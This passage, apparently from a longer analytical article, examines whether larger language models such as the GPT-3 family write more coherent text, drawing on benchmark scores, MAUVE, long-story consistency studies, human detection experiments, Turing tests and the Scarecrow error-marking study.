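LAMBADA also gives a rough check on Gwern Branwen's argument that later improvements should be in coherence. The loss on the missing words, calculated from perplexity, falls by 1.82 nats, from 2.92 for the smallest model to 1.10 for the largest. The Hoffmann formula predicts a drop of 0.66 nats on ordinary text. Between the 13B and 175B models, the loss on the missing words falls by 0.17 nats, compared with a predicted 0.09 on ordinary text. The loss on the missing words therefore falls two to three times as much as the predicted loss on ordinary text. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it,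 since the missing words are harder than the average token and leave the small models more room to improve.

Scores follow model size slightly less closely when the prompt includes worked examples. For LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues wrote fifteen examples as fill-in-the-blank questions, so that a model could infer that the answer must be a single word. This format raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%. The 760M model scored 63.2%, higher than the 1.3B model's 57.0%. That reversal may reflect how well each model picked up the format more than how well it followed the passages. On HellaSwag and StoryCloze, each larger model still scored higher than the one below it when given worked examples.

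### Test passages in the training data

A model could also do well on LAMBADA because the passages were in its training text. OpenAI tried to remove test material from that text, but a bug in the filter left some in. Brown and colleagues found that 2,209 of the 5,153 LAMBADA passages shared a run of 13 words with a training document.

This matters for the ranking because larger models can memorize more, but the effect seems small. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175B model got 86.9% of the flagged passages right and 86.0% of the others. Memorization could still have helped if the unflagged passages happened to be easier, but the researchers thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so exactly, since removing flagged items barely changed the scores on most of their other tests. These changes were also not noticeably different for small models, which are unlikely to be memorizing.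 The other two tests had little overlap, at 152 of 10,042 items for HellaSwag and 2 of 1,871 for StoryCloze.

### Choosing a good ending and writing one

A high score on these tests doesn't mean that a model can write a coherent story, partly because the tests only record which ending the model gives a higher probability. If Bob's gratitude gets a slightly higher probability than his bitterness, the model gets full marks for the item. But when the model generates text, it will often sample the slightly less probable continuation.

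In the tests, people also wrote all the text before the answer, whereas a model writing a story has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. If each new sentence has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, few five-sentence stories will contain a contradiction, but about 40% of fifty-sentence stories will.

A model can be good at choosing a story's ending without being good at writing stories. The best StoryCloze score at the time was 91.8%, well above the 175B model's 83.2%, and came from a system built on BERT, a kind of model designed to fill gaps in existing text. The largest standard BERT has about 350 million parameters and would be a poor choice for writing a story, but this system had been trained on the task itself. Similarly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on HellaSwag scored 75.4% on that test, higher than the 13B GPT-3 model. The test scores are therefore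 poor evidence for comparing the writing of models from different families, but they are good evidence about the GPT-3 family because all eight models had the same training text and none was trained on the tasks.

### Comparing generated text with human text

Other automatic measures use text that the models have written. One of the best known is MAUVE, introduced in 2021, which scores how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles a collection of human ones. The calculation has several steps:

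1. Researchers collect several thousand human texts and have the model write as many of its own, for instance by continuing the openings of web pages.
2. A separate language model reads each text and turns it into a list of numbers that summarizes it. Similar texts get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts all the texts, human and machine, into a few hundred groups of similar ones.
4. The share of human texts in each group gives a distribution P, and the share of machine texts gives a distribution Q.
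5. The researchers compare P and Q by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and convert the result into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

The last step needs some care, because a direct comparison can break down. If some of the machine texts repeat one phrase endlessly and no human text does, P is zero for that group and the divergence of Q from P is infinite. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each distribution with a blend of the two:

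R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

The divergence of Q from R_λ is larger when the model writes text that people don't, such as endless repetition, and the divergence of P from R_λ is larger when the model fails to write text that people do. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R_λ)), where c is a constant that sets the scale. MAUVE is the area under that curve, so it penalizes both kinds of error.

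MAUVE's developers tested it on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, whose four sizes are close to those of the four smallest GPT-3 models. Each model continued web pages both by sampling from its full probabilities and by top-p sampling with p at 0.9 or 0.95. The developers also showed crowd workers pairs of continuations and asked which was more likely to have been written by a person, which made more sense and which was more interesting. They used a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn these choices into a score for each source of text, similar to a chess rating.

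| GPT-2 model | MAUVE, full sampling | MAUVE, top-p | Human-likeness, full sampling | Human-likeness, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0.589 | 0.878 | −27.5 | −15.8 |
| 355M | 0.373 | 0.915 | −30.8 | −3.4 |
| 774M | 0.845 | 0.936 | −6.9 | 12.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.882 | 0.940 | 9.0 | 15.7 |

When the models generated text with top-p sampling, the four ranked in order of size on both MAUVE and the crowd workers' ratings. But with full sampling, the 355M model ranked below the 124M model on both. Human-written continuations scored 47.3 for human-likeness, far above all four models.

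The sampling method affected MAUVE scores about as much as model size did. The 124M model with top-p sampling scored 0.878, almost the same as the 1.5B model without it (0.882). The crowd workers, however, found the larger model's text considerably more human-like.

Across the eight combinations of model and sampling method, the rank correlation between MAUVE and the workers' choices was 0.95 for human-likeness, 0.86 for making sense and 0.81 for being interesting. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. The correlation for interest was lower partly because of another reversal, in which the workers found the 124M model's text more interesting than the 355M model's with top-p sampling. MAUVE seems to track how human-like a text is better than how interesting it is, though eight combinations are too few to say much about the differences between these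 correlations.

MAUVE is also an indirect measure of coherence. A high score means that a model produces roughly the same kinds of text as people, in roughly the same proportions. Because MAUVE scores whole collections, it can't identify which story contradicts itself, and it may group a story in which a dead character speaks with one that has no such contradiction.

### Stories that run for twenty steps

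A more direct approach is to have a model tell a long story and check it for contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with interactive stories of up to 20 steps. Each story starts from a description of a world with five characters, such as the opening of *Hamlet* or a simulated small town. At every step, a fixed rule selects one of the actions available to the player's character, and the model narrates what happens next. Twelve models each played out 42 openings under 12 set-ups, some of which added separate calls to the model to plan, keep a record of the world or decide what other characters do.

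The researchers used three scores, each out of 100. Coverage is the share of the planned steps that the model produced. Consistency measures how long a story goes before it contradicts an established fact without explaining the change. Richness combines how often consequential events happen with how varied they are. Panels of AI judges assessed consistency and richness, and their consistency verdicts matched human labels for about 86% of a sample of 120 stories.

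Five of the models are from the Qwen2.5 family and range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The line fitted to their coverage scores rises by about 19 percentage points for each doubling of size, from about zero for the smallest model to about 87% for the largest. The lines for the other two scores, consistency and richness, rise by 6.6 and 4.0 points per doubling, but neither score rose with every increase in size. Chen and colleagues concluded that size strongly predicts how long a model can keep a story going, but not how coherent the story is or how much happens in it.

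Even the clear result on coverage only partly reflects storytelling ability. Of the 6,048 stories in the study, just four stopped early because the plot had properly ended. The rest of the shortfall came from technical failures, such as output in the wrong format, and set-ups with extra components gave a model more chances to fail. A small model that could tell a decent story might still have scored badly because it could not follow the required format.

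These failures also make the consistency scores hard to compare, because of a survivorship problem. A story that breaks off at step 3 can't contradict itself at step 12, so a model that fails early may look more consistent than one that finishes. Chen and colleagues handled this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before its end. At each step k, they counted the stories still running without an earlier contradiction, Y_k, and those that contradicted themselves for the first time, D_k. The estimated share of stories still free of contradictions after step t is:

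S(t) = (1 − D_1/Y_1) × (1 − D_2/Y_2) × … × (1 − D_t/Y_t)

A story that breaks off is dropped from the count at that point, and is not treated as a contradiction or as consistent for the steps it never reached. The main consistency score is the average of S(t) over the 20 steps.

The method can't provide evidence about steps that no story reached. If all of a model's stories break off by step 3 without a contradiction, the main score carries the last estimate forward and gives the model a perfect 100. A stricter version, which counts every step after the last surviving story as zero, gives it 15. The two versions agree in 119 of the study's 144 combinations of model and set-up, and most of the disagreements involve Qwen models with few surviving stories. The method also assumes that the stories that broke off would have stayed about as consistent as the others, which is doubtful if a model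 tends to lose track of the format and the plot at the same time. The study therefore doesn't establish whether size improves consistency among the smallest models, because too few of their stories lasted long enough.

The results don't transfer directly to GPT-3, since the Qwen2.5 models had post-training and the eight GPT-3 base models did not. But they do show how much a short test like StoryCloze, whose stories are five sentences long, can miss. Among the six strongest models in the study, which came from several companies, 56% of the first contradictions appeared after step 10. Among the six Qwen models, which included one newer and larger than the Qwen2.5 series, the figure was 37%.

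## Can people tell the text from human writing?

Brown and colleagues also tested text that the GPT-3 models wrote. They showed people news articles, some real and some by GPT-3, and asked which were which. They measured detection accuracy, the share of articles that readers labeled correctly. Guessing would score 50%. Since language models learn to imitate human writing, the researchers treated low accuracy as a sign of quality.

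### The news experiment

The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 stories published on newser.com in early 2020, none of which were in the models' training text. Each model received three other news articles as examples, then a title and subtitle, and wrote the story. It wrote five versions per headline, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article, so nobody could choose the best one.

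About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model, and no one took part twice. Each quiz had 25 articles of about 200 words, roughly half of them real. It came in two versions, which swapped the real and model-written stories under each headline. For each article, people chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The accuracy figures leave out the "I don't know" answers.

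Another group read articles from a deliberately bad control model, to check that participants were paying attention. The control model had 160 million parameters, received neither the headline nor the examples, and used extra randomness in its sampling.

| Model | Detection accuracy | 95% confidence interval | People counted | Average length of the model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 86% | 83–90% | 69 | 216 words |
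| 125M | 76% | 72–80% | 73 | 188 words |
| 350M | 61% | 58–65% | 73 | 202 words |
| 760M | 68% | 64–72% | 57 | 200 words |
| 1.3B | 62% | 59–65% | 65 | 199 words |
| 2.7B | 62% | 58–65% | 69 | 202 words |
| 6.7B | 60% | 56–63% | 71 | 195 words |
| 13B | 55% | 52–58% | 68 | 209 words |
| 175B | 52% | 49–54% | 71 | 216 words |

Readers' accuracy falls from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest, and the confidence interval for the largest includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Readers also spent more time on the quiz when the model was larger, so haste doesn't explain why they did worse.

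Earlier research had found that people detect machine text better when they read more of it, so Brown and colleagues ran a follow-up with longer articles. They used 12 Reuters world news stories averaging 569 words, and the 175B model's versions averaged 498. To encourage careful reading, they revealed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and added comprehension questions. Accuracy was again 52% for the 175B model, with an interval of 48–57%, against 88% for the control. The follow-up included no other GPT-3 model, so it can't help rank the models. Its articles also filled only about a third of GPT-3's context window, so it doesn't show how well readers would do with longer stories.

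### Does each larger model do better?

Brown and colleagues tested each model only against the control. Text from all eight models was significantly harder to detect than the control's, but this is weak evidence because the control was deliberately bad. They also fitted a power law to the detection accuracies, but a power law can only slope one way, so it can't show whether a larger model did worse than a smaller one. Testing the strong version of the claim, that each model writes better than every smaller one, requires comparing the models with one another.

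In 24 of the 28 pairs of models, readers were less accurate at identifying the larger model's text, as expected. Accuracy was the same, 62%, for the 1.3B and 2.7B models. In the other three pairs, the 350M model was harder to detect than a larger model (the 760M, 1.3B or 2.7B). The rank correlation between size and difficulty of detection is strong, at about 0.85, where 1 would mean that difficulty always rose with size.

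Some of these differences may be luck. The published intervals allow a rough check. Half the width of a 95% interval, divided by 1.96, gives the standard error s, the typical size of the random error in a model's figure. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the gap in standard errors is:

z = (a₁ − a₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The method assumes that the errors are roughly normal and that the two groups of readers are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the groups consisted of different people. The published percentages are rounded, so the results are approximate.

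The standard errors for the 760M and 350M models are about 2.0 and 1.8 points, so the 7-point gap between them is 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. A gap that large would occur about 1% of the time if the two models were equally hard to detect. But this is the most striking reversal among seven pairs of neighboring model sizes, and the chance of finding a gap that large in at least one of seven pairs is about 7%. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. The 3-point gap between the 13B and 175B models is 1.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two largest models.

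With a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, the same calculation puts 20 of the 28 pairs clearly in the expected order and one clearly in the reverse order. The differences in the other seven are too small to establish an order. Six of these are the pairs among the 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B models, which all score between 60% and 62% even though the largest has 19 times as many parameters as the smallest.

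The intervals also leave out error from the choice of articles. They reflect differences between readers, but everyone in a group judged articles from the same set of 25 outputs, which may have been better or worse than the model's usual writing. Accuracy varied a great deal between articles, and readers correctly identified one of the 175B model's only 12% of the time. Suppose accuracy on individual machine articles has a standard deviation of 20 points, which would fit a lowest score of 12% among 25. The choice of articles would then add an error of about 2 points to each model's figure, because the figure averages over 25 machine articles and they account for half of all judgments. The gap between the 760M and 350M models would shrink to 1.8 standard errors, but the gap between the smallest and largest models would still be more than 6.

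Brown and colleagues excluded people who failed a check question about using the internet. This removed 24 of the 81 people in the 760M group (30%), compared with 7% to 18% in the other groups. If some of those who remained had also looked the articles up, the 760M model's figure would be too high. Without that model, only two reversals are left, each of one point.

Detection accuracy doesn't track prediction loss in a simple way either. By the Hoffmann formula, loss falls by 0.32 nats from the 350M model to the 6.7B model, but accuracy falls by only one percentage point. From 6.7B to 175B, loss falls by 0.13 nats and accuracy by eight points. The last improvements in loss may remove the errors readers notice, or 25 articles per model may be too few to measure the middle of the range well.

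### Other comparisons of size

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest only later that year. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company explained that larger models tend to produce coherent text more reliably, and that it was worried about their misuse.

In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Sarah Kreps and colleagues tested news stories from three of the GPT-2 models (355M, 774M and 1.5B). In one experiment, each group of 125 people read either a *New York Times* story about North Korea or a GPT-2 version of it. The researchers found that people were largely unable to tell machine text from human text. However, the researchers were mainly interested in how credible the stories seemed, and a story can be credible without being well written. According to the methods appendix, the surveys for the three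 models took place on different dates, so differences between the models could partly reflect who took part.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared GPT-3 175B with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on stories, local news and recipes. Each genre had 50 human texts and 50 from each model. Both models ran at temperature 0.7 with three human-written examples in the prompt. The researchers cut each text off at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. For each combination of model and genre, 130 crowd workers judged five texts each.

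They then repeated the GPT-3 part with new workers, who first had brief training. The most effective training was three practice rounds, after which the workers saw the right answer and an explanation.

| Genre | GPT-2, 1.5B | GPT-3 175B | GPT-3 175B, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| All | 58% | 50% | 55% |

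GPT-3 was harder to detect than GPT-2 in every genre, and the difference was greatest for stories, the only creative genre of the three. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The human stories were also a weak standard of comparison, because they came from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and Clark and colleagues did not filter them for quality.

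The researchers analyzed 150 of the workers' explanations. Of the labels they assigned, 47% concerned the text's form, such as spelling or tone, and only 25% concerned its meaning. Some workers took features such as grammatical errors as a sign of a human writer, while others took the same features as a sign of a machine. One worker thought a GPT-3 story had to be human because its pirate wanted to be home with his wife and son. Practice doubled the share of comments about meaning, but accuracy rose by only five points.

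*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) used a game that measures detection in more detail than a yes-or-no question. Players see a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. It begins with human writing and usually switches to model-generated text at some point. Players have to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They get five points for stopping there, one point less for each sentence they are late, and none for stopping too early. The players, students in a university course on AI, found the exact boundary 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

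On stories, the players scored significantly higher against the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) than against the largest. Model size made the most significant difference of all the factors Dugan and colleagues varied. They also ran a round with GPT-3 175B, but its results were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

They gave the largest GPT-2 extra training on recipes, which cut its perplexity on new recipes from 8.98 to 4.78. This lowered its loss by 0.63 nats per token, nearly as much as the Hoffmann formula predicts between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. Most surprisingly, players did slightly better at spotting the retrained model's recipes than the ordinary model's. The sampling settings may partly explain this. Both versions used top-p sampling with p at 0.4, which drops most of the unlikely tokens, so the ordinary model was already making few of the mistakes that extra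 training would remove.

Players also had to give a reason each time they stopped. Those who cited a violation of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction earned about 2.5 points on average, while those who cited grammar earned 1.8. Failures of coherence were therefore the most reliable clues, even in text from models much weaker than GPT-3 175B.

Ordinary readers may no longer be able to detect the effect of size in newer models' writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts, nearly all from six models ranging from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human), every model's texts averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, with no significant differences among the models. GPT-4o is far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model, so this kind of test seems to stop detecting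 improvements at some point. The GPT-3 family may have been close to that point at 175 billion parameters.

### What the best possible judge could do

A score of 52% could mean that GPT-3 175B writes almost exactly as people do, or that readers miss the differences. Probability theory helps to separate the two. Suppose a judge sees one text, equally likely to come from a person or a model, and knows the probability P(x) that a person would write text x and the probability Q(x) that the model would. The best strategy is to name whichever source was more likely to produce it. The judge is then right with probability ½ Σ_x max(P(x), Q(x)), which works out to:

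best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

In the earlier example about the keys, the model's probability is 10 percentage points too low for "table", 5 too high for "roof" and 5 too high for "theorem". The distance is half the sum of these gaps, or 0.10, so a perfect judge who sees one such word is right 55% of the time. Pinsker's inequality, which uses only the divergence of 0.07 nats, gives a looser upper bound of 59%.

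Small differences add up quickly over a longer text. If a text contained 50 independent choices like this one, "theorem" would appear at least once in 92% of the model's texts and in none of the human ones. A judge who checked only for that word would correctly classify 96% of an even mix of human and model texts.

No reader can be more accurate than the perfect judge, so if readers have accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1. Readers had 76% accuracy on the 125M model's articles, so the distance between those articles and human ones is at least 0.52. They had 52% accuracy on the 175B model's articles, so that distance could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model's text differs from human text, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

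The largest model's text probably differs a lot from human text. By the Hoffmann formula, the divergence adds up to nearly 100 nats over a 216-word article. A perfect judge might still fail to tell the two apart, because a few very surprising tokens could account for most of that total. But with a divergence this large, it is hard to believe that such a judge would be right only 52% of the time.

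### Why readers miss the differences

Inattention explains little of why readers were only 52% accurate on the 175B model's articles. They got 14% of judgments wrong even on the control articles, which had nothing to do with their headlines. If they always recognized a control article when they paid attention and guessed at random when they didn't, their 86% accuracy means they paid attention 72% of the time. If they paid as much attention to the 175B model's articles, their accuracy when attentive was still only about 53%.

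A better explanation is that they didn't check what the articles said. According to the subtitle of the 175B article that only 12% of readers judged correctly, Methodists who oppose gay marriage will form their own denomination. But in the story, most delegates vote to tighten the rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings, and the people who opposed those measures announce that they will leave, even though the opening describes the new denomination as "theologically and socially conservative". This contradiction about who is leaving is a serious failure of coherence in the story's central fact, yet most readers took the article for human work. Text can therefore get a low detection score even when it contains errors that an editor would catch at once.

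Readers who often use AI for writing do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine people the same 60 nonfiction articles, half from magazines and newspapers and half from GPT-4o. Four of them, who rarely used AI or never used it for writing, identified 57% of the machine articles but also labeled 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Their overall accuracy was about 52%, the same as readers' accuracy with GPT-3 175B. The other five, who often used AI for writing, were about 94% accurate. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, which included some by newer models and some that software had reworded to avoid detection.

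Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. One of the five missed nearly every article by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. But the comparison doesn't depend on how common such readers are, because one group easily detected the same articles that the other found nearly impossible to detect. A score near 50% therefore depends on the readers as much as on the text.

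Their skill at spotting AI text may not carry over to GPT-3. The clues they used most often were words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. Those habits are found in models with post-training, which the GPT-3 base models lack.

Ordinary readers have not become much better at telling AI text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Mehrotra reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026) that readers struggled to tell AI short stories from human ones.

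Software can now identify AI text that these readers can't. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and that its performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words. General-purpose models now match it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the human texts in English. When two models judged the same smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

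### Passing for human in conversation

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, lets an interrogator ask questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator message a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

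Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, but only when the models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With a minimal prompt, the same two models, unchanged in size and training, won 36% and 38% of games. GPT-4o, which had only the minimal prompt, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen later extended the conversations to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models could still pass at that length.

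The results also depended on the judges. LLaMa with the character prompt won 65% of games against paid online participants but 45% against undergraduates, who shared a campus with the human witnesses. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a report on a Turing test in Finnish, argues more generally that the outcome depends on more than the model, and notes that the earlier successes were all in English with participants in the United States.

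These results also show that text can seem human without being well written. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Interrogators were most often right when they judged by how a witness handled questions or by gaps in its knowledge, because knowing too much revealed that a witness was a machine. A model can therefore become harder to detect by writing less carefully. The GPT-3 experiment compared the model's text with edited news, so imitating human writing was closer to writing well than it is in a chat.

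### Undetectable text and creative text

Detection tests don't measure how novel or how good a text is. Most human writing is conventional, so conventional text is the most likely to pass for human. The earlier sentence about the widowed lighthouse keeper would pass easily, but the one about the lighthouse that files its taxes in herring would probably fail, and so might a really original image. Russell and colleagues found that inexperienced readers treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, which would count against any inventive writer, human or AI.

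News articles are an especially poor test of creativity. The headline and subtitle fix the subject, a good article reports events in a familiar order, and a model that added surprising details would be inventing facts. The GPT-3 experiment thus tested whether a model could produce an ordinary example of a standard form, and the 175B model's success provides little evidence about how creative its stories or poems are.

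Clark and colleagues' stories are closer to the question. Workers judging GPT-3 175B's stories against human ones were right 48% of the time, slightly below chance. But they were judging whether a person had written the opening of a story, and an unoriginal opening could pass as easily as an original one. Similarly, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers labeled only 46.6% of poems correctly. A score reliably below 50% means that the two kinds of poem differ, but readers mistake the features of AI poems for signs of a human poet.

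In the extreme case, a model copies human text. When Clark and colleagues generated their stories, GPT-2 reproduced one of the example stories almost whole nine times, and GPT-3 did so twice. The researchers replaced these copies with new stories. Readers would have had good reason to call the copies human, since a person had written nearly every word.

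## People marking errors and rating quality

Readers who only have to guess whether a person or a model wrote an article can overlook a serious contradiction, as most did in the story about the Methodists. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained people to mark each problem in a text and explain what was wrong. Other researchers asked simpler questions, such as whether a reply made sense, which let them compare more models.

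### Marking errors in news paragraphs

For their Scarecrow method, Dou and colleagues took the first sentences of news articles from January 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training text, and had each model continue them for a paragraph of roughly 80 to 145 words. The models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Grover and GPT-3 175B. Grover has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles. In the main comparison, all four ran at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.96 and no repetition penalty. The human text was the next sentences of the real articles.

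Ten crowd workers read each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. All had taken a paid training course and scored at least 90 out of 100 on its exercises. For each problem, they highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten categories, rated its severity and wrote an explanation. The workers made 41,862 marks in total on 1,308 paragraphs.

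The researchers used ten readers because any one reader misses most errors. A reader marked 35% of the words that any of the other nine called redundant. Failures of coherence are hard to spot even for people looking for them, and the figure was only 9% for self-contradictions and 2% for violations of common sense.

Eight of the ten categories are errors. The table gives shortened versions of the researchers' examples and the average number of marks on 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by ten people.

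| Category | Example | Change with model size | Marks on GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | A woman gives her children cheese toast but draws a map of it on her toast | Fell | 97 |
| Common sense | A spa makes a dress | Fell | 39 |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan | Fell | 14 |
| Off-prompt | The prompt is about dogs and the text is about dentists | No further fall from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 | 167 |
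| Grammar and usage | "Emoticons" in place of "emotions" | No further fall from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 | 126 |
| Bad math | £1,000 converts to $18,868 | No further fall from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 | 9 |
| Self-contradiction | A company will lay off many employees but won't cut their hours | Rose in larger models, lower in human text | 61 |
| Redundant | "Poor service or service that is bad" | Rose in larger models, lower in human text | 115 |

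The other two categories cover technical jargon and claims a reader would have to look up. Human text received the most marks in both, probably because real news is full of specific names and figures.

Across all ten categories, workers made an average of 4.6 marks each time they read a GPT-2 Small paragraph, 3.8 for GPT-2 XL, 3.0 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for human text. These totals make GPT-3 look closer to human writing than it was, because more of the marks on human text were for jargon and claims that a reader would need to look up.

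### Which errors became rarer

Dou and colleagues measured each type of error by the share of the text marked as containing it. By this measure, incoherence, violations of common sense and factual mistakes all became rarer as models grew, and were rarest in human text. This is the best support so far for Gwern Branwen's prediction that later improvements would be in coherence. GPT-2 XL already wrote mostly grammatical sentences, and GPT-3 was less likely to describe impossible events in them.

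The three types that stopped improving need separate explanations. Some of GPT-3's off-prompt text was on the right subject but in the wrong form. Given an opening that asked whether readers would rather be outdoors than stuck inside with ringing phones, GPT-3 produced more questions, about taking work home and covering for colleagues on holiday. Those questions are plausible web text, but they don't continue a news article. Off-prompt was also the most common error that workers marked in human text, so some off-prompt marks must be mistaken.

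The plateau in grammar errors depends on how they are counted. When the researchers counted marks and ignored their length, grammar errors fell more clearly as models got larger. The result for math errors is weak because they were rare. With only about nine marks in 500 readings, the count varied by 44% between random samples of 50 paragraphs.

Measured redundancy also depends on the counting method. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but each repetition covered more text. GPT-2 Small tended to repeat a word or phrase, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 tended to repeat an idea, as when it rephrased the same advice about productivity for several sentences. Brown and colleagues had noticed the same fault in their own samples.

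### Why the smallest model rarely contradicts itself

Workers marked fewer self-contradictions in text from GPT-2 Small than in text from most or all of the other models, which seems to reverse the expected ranking. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was too incoherent to contradict itself. A contradiction requires two statements that a reader can understand, and GPT-2 Small seldom produced them. In one of its paragraphs, workers marked every word as incoherent or off-prompt.

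An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. A paragraph with m clear statements has m(m − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Suppose a weak model makes two clear statements per paragraph, and any pair has a 20% chance of conflicting. It will average 0.2 contradictions per paragraph. If a stronger model makes eight clear statements, there are 28 pairs, so even with a 2% chance per pair it will average 0.56. Readers would find almost three times as many contradictions in the stronger model's text, even though any given pair of its statements is one-tenth as likely to conflict.

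A raw count of contradictions is therefore a poor way to compare models that differ greatly in fluency. A fairer measure would be the share of comparable statements that conflict, but Scarecrow doesn't record this. The study leaves open whether GPT-3 is more consistent than GPT-2.

### How far the size comparison goes

Only the study's comparison of GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 XL isolates size. Both models learned from the same web pages, and GPT-2 XL is about 13 times the size of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3 is about 117 times the size of GPT-2 XL, but it also learned from different and far more text. Training Grover on news reduced incoherence, common-sense errors and factual mistakes without any increase in size, so some of GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 XL may also come from its training text.

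The study includes only one GPT-3 model, so the results can't show whether the 13B model writes more coherently than the 6.7B. It also covers only single paragraphs, which Dou and colleagues chose because longer passages are harder for crowd workers to assess and would introduce narrative errors.

### Sampling settings could outweigh size

Dou and colleagues also tested GPT-3 under 14 combinations of sampling settings. Some included a frequency penalty, a type of repetition penalty that grows each time the model uses a token:

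new score = old score − (times the token has already appeared) × α

They used α = 0, meaning no penalty, and α = 1. With α = 1 and a temperature of 1, each use of a token makes it about 2.7 times less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared. After three uses, it is about 20 times less likely.

GPT-3 did worst when it always chose the most likely token with no penalty. Marked errors then covered more of its text than of GPT-2 XL's under the standard settings, so poor settings more than canceled its advantage from being 117 times larger. GPT-3 did best when it always chose the most likely token with the full penalty, which left about as few marked errors as in human text.

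Without a penalty, GPT-3 went off-prompt more often but repeated itself less as sampling became more random. The penalty reduced errors at every temperature and top-p value in the study. It also reversed the effect of randomness on the total number of errors. The most predictable settings went from having the most errors to having the fewest, probably because the penalty prevented much of the repetition they would otherwise cause.

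GPT-3's best text was still well short of human quality. One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked errors, half from this text and half from human articles, and judged which were real. After weighting by how common each type of error was, they estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% for human text. With similar numbers of marks, GPT-3's text would have had about five times as many real errors. These estimates rest on one person's judgment and leave out stray links and advertisements in the human articles.

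False alarms also affect the comparison between model sizes. Dou and colleagues expected that even more of the marks on GPT-2's text would be legitimate. If so, real errors fell faster with size than marked errors did, and some of the apparent plateaus may be partly due to readers marking acceptable sentences as errors.

### Choosing the more sensible text

*MAUVE* (2021) gave a cleaner test of size, because its four GPT-2 models were all trained on the same text. Crowd workers compared the models' continuations and chose which made more sense and which seemed more human. Among models using the same sampling method, a larger one never ranked below a smaller one on making sense, though at least one did on seeming human.

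The differences were modest. The fitted scores w can be turned back into the chance that readers prefer text i to text j:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_i − w_j)/100))

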